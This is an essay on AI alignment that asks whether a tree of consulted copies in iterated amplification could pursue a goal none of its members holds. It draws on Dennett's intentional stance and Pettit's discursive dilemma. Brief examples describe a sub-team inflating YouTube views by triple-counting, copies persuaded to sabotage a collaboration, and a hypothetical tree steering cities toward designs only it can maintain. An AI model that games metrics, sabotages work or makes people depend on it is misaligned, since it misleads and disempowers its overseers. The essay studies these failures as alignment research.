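# When a tree of consulted copies is best predicted by a goal none of its members holds

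## Trees of consulted copies and the aim of helping

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that no single person could answer or check. One copy of a person, or of a model that imitates the person, receives a question, asks further copies smaller questions and builds an answer from their replies. Each of those copies may do the same, forming a tree. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who devised the method, hopes that if every copy is trying to help whoever asked, the tree as a whole will be trying to help too. Nobody has proved this, and the tree might instead behave as if it pursued a goal that none of its copies holds.

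### One question over two levels

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) breaks down in some detail the question of which of two public transit designs a city should choose. The copy that receives the city's question is the root of the tree. It makes three subcalls, each consisting of a subquestion and the work another copy does to answer it. The first compares how useful the designs are, the second compares their total costs, and the third looks for risks in each. Each subquestion goes to a different copy, or member of the tree.

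The cost question is still too big for the member assigned to it, so that member asks four others about construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption during the works, and how to weigh money now against money later. The work at this second level is routine. The member on construction looks up comparable projects and estimates how far this one differs from them. The member on money now and later asks what interest the city would pay on its debt, what the same funds could earn elsewhere, and how much people simply prefer to have things sooner. The cost member then combines the four replies into one comparison and passes it up to the root. The root, which has seen none of the work on interest rates, weighs cost against usefulness and risk and names a design.

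Several of these steps require value judgements, and nobody gives the tree a formula for a good transit system. Christiano and colleagues say the objective is only implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. Someone could read every message in the tree without finding a statement of its purpose.

They also think the tree is easier to run than a human organisation in one respect. The copies have no careers or rival interests, so nobody has to manage incentives or office politics. That seems right, but it also means that if a tree did drift away from what its members want, politics could not be the explanation, and one would have to look at how the members split and recombine the work.

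The purpose of a tree of consulted copies is oversight. To train a model, people need some way to evaluate what it does. For the transit question, they could use their own quick judgement, which may be poor, or wait ten years for evidence about how transit systems fare. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network raise the same difficulty. People usually turn to a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want, but a capable system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. With a tree, a person who could not check a piece of work alone might check it with the help of a great many copies. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* describes the ideal as a question-answerer better informed than any particular simpler computation.

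In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said that if oversight fails, he expects machines to do almost all the thinking. Humans would be like a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates are never quite carried out, and who cannot work out whom to hold accountable.

Consulting a tree is slow and takes a lot of computation, so distillation trains a single model to predict the tree's answers directly. Copies of that model then form a new, more capable tree, and the process repeats.

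### HCH, weak and strong

The idealised form of the tree is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano introduced the name in 2016 with a man called Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect imitation of Hugh, who can consult another, and so on without end. If H(Q, M) stands for the answer Hugh gives to the question Q when he can consult M, the whole definition fits on a line:

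HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

Nobody can build this, because it requires perfect imitation and an infinitely deep tree. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of Christiano's ideas by the research non-profit Ought, describes a version that people could run. Each worker has fifteen minutes, the whole tree has a fixed number of calls to workers, and a worker who asks a subquestion hands over part of their own share of calls. Without the limit on calls, this version would be HCH.

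In weak HCH, members can only exchange questions and answers. A member cannot ask the copy that questioned it for clarification or confer with a neighboring member. In strong HCH, members can also message one another directly and read from and write to a shared memory. In later discussions, "HCH" with no adjective usually means the strong form.

With messages and shared memory, the tree can run any computer program. Ought argues that it could also do so with only subcalls and pointers, which are references to data that members can pass on without opening. Each member could then carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and would need to see only the current spot on the machine's tape.

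The tree is useful because it can run any program, but this should also make us a little uneasy about its aims. Some programs do nothing but search for a particular thing, and a member carrying out one step of such a program sees only a symbol and a rule for changing it.

### What "trying to help" means

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later called this intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of “alignment”. The principal is the person or group the system is meant to help.

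The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant goes to the shop for apples because it thinks the principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the principal wants. He says the same of an assistant that misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect. He also allows that an aligned assistant might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which is close to the worry about trees. His example of misalignment in the interview with Filan is a system that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

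Christiano admits that this is extremely imprecise. It is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. He thinks, with good reason, that it is a mistake to identify a system's motive with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximise it. The difficulty is worse for a tree, because a tree is an arrangement of many minds and the arrangement itself may never have been trained.

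An assistant will always be somewhat wrong about what its principal wants, so Christiano puts more weight on a second property, corrigibility. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word as broadly as possible, though other writers often use it only for an AI that lets people switch it off. In this broad sense, a corrigible agent helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and helps them stay in effective control of their resources. According to Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, corrigibility in a text conversation means cooperating with the other person by being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions.

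The case for amplification relies on corrigibility to counter the errors that delegation introduces. A message loses something each time one copy delegates to another. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of the method that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, concedes that a delegate a hundred layers down would by default have an extremely distorted idea of what the principal cares about. Christiano replies that a corrigible agent with even a rough picture of the principal's wishes wants to improve it, because it knows that the principal would want that too. Errors should then tend to shrink. He describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, rather than a balance beam from which a system could fall at any moment.

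He applies the same thought to trees. As people build more powerful compound agents, the values of those agents may drift, but a compound agent will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. The argument works only if the compound agent is itself corrigible. Having corrigible members is not enough unless something guarantees that the whole inherits their corrigibility.

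### Members who never see the whole question

Some messages might persuade a well-meaning member to stop helping. Christiano imagines a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the collaboration. Ten copies who read the same argument would all become saboteurs, so adding copies alone gives no protection. As a defence, he proposes meta-execution, a way for the tree to answer a question without any member having to look at the whole question.

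Each member is asked roughly "what should an agent do next, given the situation behind this pointer?" instead of the original question. The member may open the pointer, pass it on unopened, start a fresh copy, send a message to a copy or reply. Opening the pointer reveals only the next layer. In Ought's illustration, the first pointer leads to a question that starts with a certain word, a second leads to that word, which starts with a certain letter, and a third leads to the letter, an R. This indirection turns a decision that one person would have made at a glance into a tree of smaller decisions.

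*Universality and security amplification* explains why this might help. Let k measure the complexity of a query. Christiano's provisional measure, which he is sure is not the right one, is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person making up queries at random, by any strategy that is not actively malicious, would produce Q. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest message that can corrupt a member, and k_0 the complexity of the basic queries that members cannot usefully split further. If k_A is greater than k_0, members can break a dangerous query into pieces that are each too simple to do harm, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of a number like 10³⁰.

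Meta-execution makes the system less skilled. If no member reads a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may have no knowledge of French left and be able only to advise consulting a dictionary. Meta-execution also makes failures harder to see, which matters more here. Ought worries that every worker may do their best in the context they see, and take no step that looks like a mistake to them, while a failure of the whole goes unnoticed because nobody can see the whole computation. Ought suggests that members could call up a record of the entire tree and put subquestions about it to new members. But the new members would also see only fragments, and Ought suspects that reasoning about a huge computation in fragments is hard for the same reasons that made the original problem hard.

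### The members and the whole

Ought's intended rule is that each member returns whatever is most helpful to the agent that created it. A member deep in the tree, deciding whether a word begins with R, cannot see the principal and may have no way to tell that there is one. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* even allows that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with someone it cannot recognise. Strictly, then, "every member is trying to help" means that every member is trying to help the member above it, and the principal's wishes reach the bottom of the tree only through the long series of members in between.

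The *FAQ* gives a small example of how this can go wrong. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of members proposes a subgoal, more views, and another group, which does not understand what the views are for, competently raises the figure by counting every view three times. Some members in this example were aiming at the view count. It would be odder, and harder to detect, if the tree's answers together fitted a goal that no member held at any level. Could the tree be trying to do something other than help, even though each member is trying to help?

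Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a persistent critic of the method, doubted that the members' alignment would carry over to the whole tree. His *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* includes Christiano's reply that specific optimisation pressures in a system produce misalignment. Christiano plans to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. The plan's success then depends almost entirely on how the agents are combined, and Christiano grants elsewhere that a group of corrigible members need not be corrigible.

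Whether the tree is good at its job is a separate question, and much of the argument about amplification has been about that question. Yudkowsky is asking about competence when he asks what copies could achieve if each ran for at most a day. Christiano and colleagues also tested competence in their experiments. They trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program replaced the person who splits the questions. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. These results are encouraging about what a tree can do, but in a puzzle with one correct answer, an unhelpful aim could show up only as a wrong answer.

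Either property can be present without the other. A tree that has lost the ability to translate French may still be trying to do so, and a tree that plans superbly may be pursuing the wrong goal. Christiano's definition sets aside every failure of knowledge and ability, so bad answers alone don't show that amplification loses the intention to help. A critic who claims that it does must show that the tree is trying to do something else, which requires a meaning of "trying" that can apply to a tree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance provides one: a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts what it does.

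## The intentional stance: ascribing goals because they predict

Dennett offered the stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) only as a strategy for prediction, and left open whether the systems really had beliefs. Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts. If Dennett is right, people could learn what goal to ascribe to a tree of copies by watching how it answers questions, without first finding where in the tree the goal is located.

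### Three stances

There are three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the predictor uses the laws of physics and knowledge of the machine's materials to trace the electrical signals through its circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. The physical stance is still the right one for breakdowns, since someone who knows the machine has no power can predict that it will not reply. From the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes that every part works as designed. Someone with a copy of the program can then work out the move by following its instructions. In the same way, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

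From the intentional stance, the predictor treats the machine as a rational agent and asks which move would best serve its goals, given the rules and what it knows about the position. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. One person can use all three stances on the same machine, taking the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to rewrite its program and the physical stance to repair it.

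*True Believers* breaks the intentional stance into steps. The predictor decides to treat a system as rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then predicts that the system will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. In this non-moral sense of "ought", a system ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. It ought to want what is good for it, which for a person includes survival, food and comfort, and whatever it believes to be the best means to those ends. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese at a hole on the right. It ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and it ought to want the cheese and not the cat, so the predictor expects it to go right.

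Departures from these rules need explaining. A false belief usually arises from true ones, as when someone believes a lie because the person who told it is normally reliable. A bizarre or self-harming desire needs a special explanation before anyone should ascribe it. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as the system makes mistakes.

A single act cannot show both what someone believes and what he wants, because we infer each from the other. A man standing under a tree shows that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and he shows that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circularity by looking at behaviour over the long run and at what the system needs, and for living things he trusts natural selection to have brought the two into line. We cannot appeal to natural selection for a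 newly assembled tree of copies. The obvious starting point is its builders' purpose, which was to help the principal, so a claim that the tree of copies wants something else would need one of Dennett's special stories.

### From a stone to a chess computer

One could say that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground and believes that straight down is the shortest way, but only if one already knows which way stones fall. Dennett raised the same problem in a lecture, using the lectern as his example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If this is enough for having a goal, then everything has goals, and saying that a tree of copies has one would be uninformative.

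Dennett replies that the ascription does not help us predict anything we could not already predict. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we picked a belief and a desire to fit. A terror of moving would have fitted just as well. The same fault can be harder to spot in complicated cases. Whatever answers a tree gives, someone can say afterwards that it wanted to give exactly those answers. The ascription is useful only if it is made before the answers are given and some possible answers would count against it.

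A thermostat is a less trivial case. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can usefully predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. But an engineer can describe the whole mechanism almost as briefly, and the beliefs, of which Dennett allows about half a dozen, have very little content. He notes that the same device, with different attachments, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it can hardly have a concept of heat. He then imagines an improved thermostat that can see people shivering, infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer things the device could be controlling other than the temperature of a room. Dennett finds no point along the way at which real beliefs begin.

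Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a condition that helps explain why the simple thermostat is a poor example. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing that all these movements share and that the animal's other movements lack. They belong together because they are all ways of getting food. A simple thermostat has only one way to warm the room, so its mechanism accounts for everything its behaviours have in common. For a tree of copies, this suggests looking for one outcome that the tree keeps reaching by different routes.

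The intentional stance helps predict a chess computer's moves. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and Dennett estimates that the stance can usually rule out about ninety per cent of the legal moves. Often it cannot identify the exact move the computer will make. Similarly, it is bad at predicting the exact words of a politician's speech, though good at predicting which side the politician will take.

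The stance also helps predict behavior in new situations. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. Somebody then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step, because it wants the food.

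### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses pictures made of dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which gives five black bars, and added random noise, more to some pictures than others. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot, whatever the picture. When there is little noise, a shorter description can give the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

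Noise reduces the saving. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so a picture with twenty exceptions takes about 200 bits, plus a few for the rule. With ninety exceptions, this method saves nothing. Better codes exist, and if a random quarter of the dots break the rule, the theoretical minimum is about 730 bits, which is still less than 900. If half of them do, no code can save anything and the bars are no longer visible. But it may often be enough to know that the picture shows bars with 25 per cent noise, without knowing which dots are exceptions. An ascribed goal is usually a description of this sort, which predicts most of what a system does and allows for a certain rate of error.

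Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to goals. It is played on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. Anyone patient enough can predict the grid's whole future from this rule. Yet some groups of cells drift across the grid like moving objects, and in principle people could use them to build a computer that runs any program. One such design would fill about 10¹³ cells.

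Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. A predictor could apply the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Or the predictor could ignore the cells and work out White's best move, which a person can do without a computer, though they will occasionally make mistakes. Checkmate is by far the most useful thing to have in mind when predicting the grid, even though no cell is trying to achieve it, since cells only count their neighbours.

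The chess program's aim of checkmate can be traced to the people who wrote it, but Dennett thinks that order does not always need a source like that. He disagrees here with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett argues that order can also arise from the combined effect of a great many small events. To illustrate this, he made another set of barred pictures, starting with dots that merely tended to cluster around five positions. A program then repeatedly chose a column of three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although the program contained no instruction about edges. He thinks that selection can preserve rules of good design in a similar way, even if they are not written anywhere in the system, just as a bird's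 wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

If this is right, a tree's answers could fit a goal that no member had and no message stated. The pictures show only that this is possible, and a pattern of edges is very different from a pattern of choices.

### How real the goals are

The usefulness of the intentional stance depends on how much the predictor knows and how fast it can calculate, so goals may seem to be only a convenience for predictors who can't work from the physics alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this with Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything that happens on Wall Street by following the particles. The Martians would not need the intentional stance, which raises the question of whether, from their point of view, people have no beliefs.

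Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They can predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. Dennett calls his position mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists are right to use even though nobody will find one by cutting an object open.

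Observers still have some choice about which beliefs and goals to ascribe. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, and bet on what she will do. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones that she will not. If Brown is right, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order for dinner. Both might make money over the years. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. He allows that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for instance when its defenders have to invent stranger and stranger beliefs to save it.

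Two observers of a tree could end up in the same position. One says that the tree is trying to help and often makes mistakes, the other says that it is pursuing something else and often fails, and both predict its behaviour fairly well. Dennett does not guarantee that there is then a yes-or-no answer to whether the tree is aligned. Tyler Millhouse (2021) wants a firmer realism and proposes a stricter test. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. Other researchers have tried to measure directly how well a goal predicts behaviour.

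### As-if goals and Block's machine

The philosopher John Searle thought prediction was the wrong test. Thoughts are about things, which philosophers call intentionality, and Searle held that only some systems have it in their own right. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) he imagined himself in a room, following English rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. In later work he distinguished intrinsic intentionality, such as a thirsty person's desire for water, from the "as-if" kind, such as the thirst of a lawn in a drought. In his view, a chess computer wants to win only in the as-if sense.

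Dennett thinks that any attempt to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely handy to treat as having them would never end, or would end in an arbitrary ruling. *Get Real* (1994), his reply to a group of critics, discusses Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was then building. Dennett says that hearing Cog lacked intrinsic intentionality would not impress the team unless somebody could show that Cog would blunder about or fail to learn something as a result.

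Searle may still be right about minds, but his objection doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose a tree advises many cities on public transit, and its answers keep steering them towards designs that only the tree can maintain. The cities have the same problem whether the tree's aim is intrinsic or as-if. The distinction matters more for the word "trying" in Christiano's definition of alignment, because that definition is about motives.

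Ned Block's objection concerns how a system produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers stores every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. After each remark from the person, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would always talk sensibly, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on display is the programmers'.

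Block was arguing against the idea that a capacity for sensible answers is enough for intelligence. His machine is also a problem for Dennett, because one could predict it very well by treating it as a person with Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires. *True Believers* contains material for a reply. Dennett observes there that a small increase in what a system can do tends to multiply its internal complexity, until the demands exceed what the largest computers can handle, and that brains must have found some compact way to avoid this growth. Block's machine doesn't avoid it. If the other speaker chose from only a thousand remarks at each of thirty turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁹⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that people could build and that talked this well would have to work out its answers in some other way.

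That is a good reason to trust the stance in practice, but it does not refute Block, whose argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection to him, that the problem lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes.

Block seems right that it matters where a performance comes from. He gives the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but the brilliance is the grandmasters'. Similarly, if a tree's answers all serve some aim because one member planned them that way, the aim belongs to that member. A divergent goal is one that best predicts the tree's answers even though no member holds it. To establish that a tree has one, one would have to examine the members as well as the answers.

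### Systems with more than one mind

Dennett never requires an intentional system to be a single body or mind. In *Intentional Systems* he says that people treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever the machines are made of, wherever they came from and whether or not they are conscious. He adds that a successful prediction from this stance neither confirms nor refutes any account of how the system works inside. On these terms, a firm, a committee or a tree of copies can qualify if the stance predicts its behavior.

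Dennett also describes scientists who treat the parts of a single mind as little people who read and send messages. He calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, because the theorist must later replace each little person with a mechanism that needs no understanding. In a tree of copies, the members are people, or models that imitate people, and they really do read their messages and try to answer them. A predictor can therefore take the intentional stance towards each member and also towards the whole tree, and Dennett's account doesn't require the two sets of goals to agree.

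## Groups that hold judgements and goals their members reject

Three people own the company they work for. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on equipment that would protect them from electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment would work and each of them could bear the loss. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the workers these opinions:

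| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the equipment work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could each bear the loss? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give up the rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each worker rejects one condition and therefore opposes giving up the rise, but a majority of 2 to 1 accepts each condition. If a chairperson holds a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the rise even though everyone in it judges that it shouldn't.

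Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract existed, and a different two that the defendant broke it, so only one judge thinks the defendant liable. With two conditions, at least one judge must accept the conclusion, because each condition has at most one opponent. With three, each judge can reject a different condition, so all three reject the conclusion even though a majority accepts every condition.

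The workers could vote directly on the pay rise instead. The company would then have judged that all three conditions are met but rejected the conclusion that follows from them. Or they could let the vote on the pay rise stand and overrule the majority on one of the conditions. Pettit thinks that a group with a purpose cannot keep contradicting itself or abandoning its earlier decisions for long. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September a majority may favour spending more on everything else as well, even though each member's views are consistent. A party that announced all three policies would be ridiculed, so it will often decide the new question by following its earlier votes, whatever its members now think.

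### When a group counts as an agent

Pettit does not find this mysterious. If somebody recreated the three workers with the same opinions and the same willingness to follow the procedure, the company would make the same decision. But their opinions about the pay rise are not enough to predict it. The three owners of a second company might reject all three conditions. They would also be unanimous against giving up the rise, and the same procedure would lead their company to keep it. The owners of both companies would give the same answer about the pay rise, but the companies would make opposite decisions. List and Pettit (2005), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgement on one proposition generally depends on its members' judgements across many propositions.

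*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) sets out three conditions for being an agent, which List and Pettit developed in an earlier book. An agent has beliefs about the world, which List calls representational states, and desires or goals, which he calls motivational states. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The workers' company arguably does too, with its recorded verdicts as beliefs, its purpose and decisions as motives, and its orders for equipment as actions. The pedestrians on a street do not meet the conditions as a group, and according to List, neither do workers who go on strike together, since each remains a separate agent.

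Pettit extends the argument from judgements to intentions. When the chairperson announces that the company will forgo the rise, no worker yet intends that it should. After the decision, and because of it, the workers form intentions to play their parts. The company's intention therefore helps cause the workers' intentions and cannot consist of them.

The second of the three conditions, having motivational states, is the difficult one for a tree of copies. The tree's messages and shared memory could serve as beliefs, and it acts through its answers. But its purpose isn't written in any message, so nobody can look up its motivational states as one might look up a company's in the minutes of a meeting.

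Deborah Tollefsen requires less of a group before treating it as having beliefs and goals. Her *Organizations as true believers* (2002) applies the intentional stance to organisations directly. Suppose the price of petrol rises. An observer who assumes that Ford wants to avoid losing money, and that it believes people buy fewer large vehicles when fuel is expensive, can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles. The observer does not need to know who at Ford sets the prices. In a review of Tollefsen's 2015 book *Groups as Agents*, Ritchie explains that for Tollefsen, attributing beliefs and goals to a group is justified when doing so explains and predicts well, by the same rules that people use to make sense of one another. Ritchie points out that Tollefsen assumes this view of minds in the book without arguing for it, and leaves open whose interpretation counts when observers disagree.

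The Ford example is convincing but limited, because most of Ford's managers presumably want to avoid losing money too. An observer could predict the company perfectly without learning whether its goals differ from its managers' goals. To learn that, someone has to examine how the company works internally. *Explaining collective agency* argues, against versions of Tollefsen's approach, that interpreters should not treat an organisation as a black box.

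### Where the intention comes from

The unanimous vote is hard to reconcile with many people's first thought, that talk of a group's beliefs is shorthand for talk of its members' beliefs. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view, holding that to call the working class determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most workers are. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* is also hard to reconcile with it. A group of politicians votes for a ban that none of them personally supports, because their constituents demand it, and people then say that the group believes in the ban.

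Some philosophers, including K. Brad Wray, reply that groups can accept things but not believe them. People can choose to accept a claim because it suits their goals, but they cannot choose to believe it. These philosophers may well be right, and their distinction describes much of what happens in a tree. A member told to assume that the ground is sound will estimate the cost of a tunnel on that basis, whatever it thinks about the ground. But a city that follows the tree's advice will build the same tunnel whether the tree believed its premises or only accepted them.

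Manuel Velasquez raised a different objection, disputing the philosopher Peter French's argument that a corporation has its own intentions. French had based that argument on the corporation's internal decision structure, meaning its chart of who answers to whom and its rules for making decisions, which he said turns the acts of many people into one corporate act. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts Velasquez's 1983 reply that actions always begin with a corporation's members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. Twenty years later he added that only people have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist. On his view, a corporation has intentions only in the as-if sense in which Searle said a lawn can be thirsty, either because it behaves somewhat like a person or because someone, such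 as a lawmaker, declares that others must treat it like one.

Velasquez is right that the workers cast all the votes in Pettit's example, just as members write all the messages in a tree. It is harder to say whose intention the company carries out when it forgoes the pay rise. Velasquez could answer that all three workers intended to follow the procedure, whatever the result, and that does trace the decision back to them. But an outsider who knew only what the workers wanted done about their pay would still predict the wrong decision. People who rely on a tree would be in the same position if they knew only that its members meant well.

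Other critics accept the example but doubt the conclusion List and Pettit draw from it. In their later book, they argue that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this does not follow merely from the fact that groups must often believe things that few of their members believe. The reply seems sound, because anyone who knows the procedure and has the workers' full table of opinions can work out the company's decision in a few seconds. A tree's records would allow the same in principle, though there may be millions of messages to go through.

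*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test in which the dilemma revealed no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. The findings suggested instead that people expect a different degree of rationality from individuals than from majority votes. On this view, the dilemma has no bearing on whether groups have minds, but it is a problem for people who design institutions, including the builders of a tree.

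### Three copies and three files

Pettit's workers differ in what they believe and in how much pay each can afford to lose. Copies of one person share that person's values and start out with the same beliefs. But a tree is meant to spare each member from reading everything, and copies that have read different things will come to different conclusions.

Suppose a city asks whether to build a rail tunnel. All the copies agree that the city should build it only if the ground is sound, enough people will ride and the cost is within budget. They start by giving each condition an even chance of being met. Three copies then each read a different file. Each file contains evidence that multiplies the odds of two conditions by nine and divides the odds of the other by nine. Each reader therefore gives two conditions a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the conditions are independent, the chance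 that all three are met is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08.

| Reader | Sound ground | Enough riders | Within budget | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Copy 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Copy 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| A copy with all three files | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

All three copies say no when the root asks them about the tunnel, but the root recommends the tunnel if it instead asks about one condition at a time and follows the majority answer on each.

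With these numbers the recommendation is a good one. If the files are independent of one another, a copy that had read all three would have two pieces of favourable evidence and one unfavourable piece about every condition, and would put the chance of success at 0.73. Each of the three copies would change its mind if it knew what the others knew. If the evidence were weaker and each piece changed the odds only by a factor of three, the votes would be the same, but a copy with all three files would give each condition a probability of 0.75 and all three together about 0.42, so it would reject the tunnel. A root that receives only votes cannot distinguish these cases. The problem is worse if one file contains a survey proving that the tunnel would flood and the other files don't mention water, because the two copies that don't know about the flooding can outvote the one that does.

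This can happen without votes. Suppose the root asks only one member about each condition, as in the transit example, and happens to ask Copy 1 about the ground, Copy 2 about the budget and Copy 3 about the riders. Each honestly answers yes. The root combines their answers into a recommendation that none of the three would have made, because each doubts a condition it was not asked about.

A tree is more exposed to this than the company in two respects. The workers could choose not to vote condition by condition, but a tree works by splitting questions. The workers can also cheat, which copies honestly trying to help would not do. If Worker A sees where the votes are heading, he can pretend to think the danger slight, and the company will keep the pay rise.

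However, the root is also a member, and after hearing three yeses it will probably share the tree's judgement that the city should build the tunnel. It is then like a manager who holds an opinion that all of the manager's informants reject, which is common enough in human organisations. For no member to hold the judgement, the root would have to pass on the result without forming an opinion about it. That could happen under meta-execution, where members handle pointers they have not opened and the root may never learn that the question concerns a tunnel.

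The root can also guard against this easily by asking each copy for its opinion of the whole proposal as well as its answer on one condition. If all three copies said no to the proposal but yes on their conditions, the root could tell that something was wrong and pass each copy's file on to the others. This gets harder as the tree gets deeper, because a member far from the root may never have seen the proposal that its answer will help to decide.

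### From a judgement to a goal

The workers in Pettit's company all still care about safety and pay, but they disagree with the company about how to pursue these shared ends. Pettit's argument starts from groups that already have a common purpose, and the intention he finds in the group but in none of its members is about means. The tunnel case is similar. A goal of good transport for the city, together with a belief that the three conditions are met, explains the tree's recommendation more simply than a liking for tunnels does.

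Organisations can also have serious faults that are not goals. List recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, and the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The company as a whole was at fault, but nobody concluded that sinking its ferries was one of its goals.

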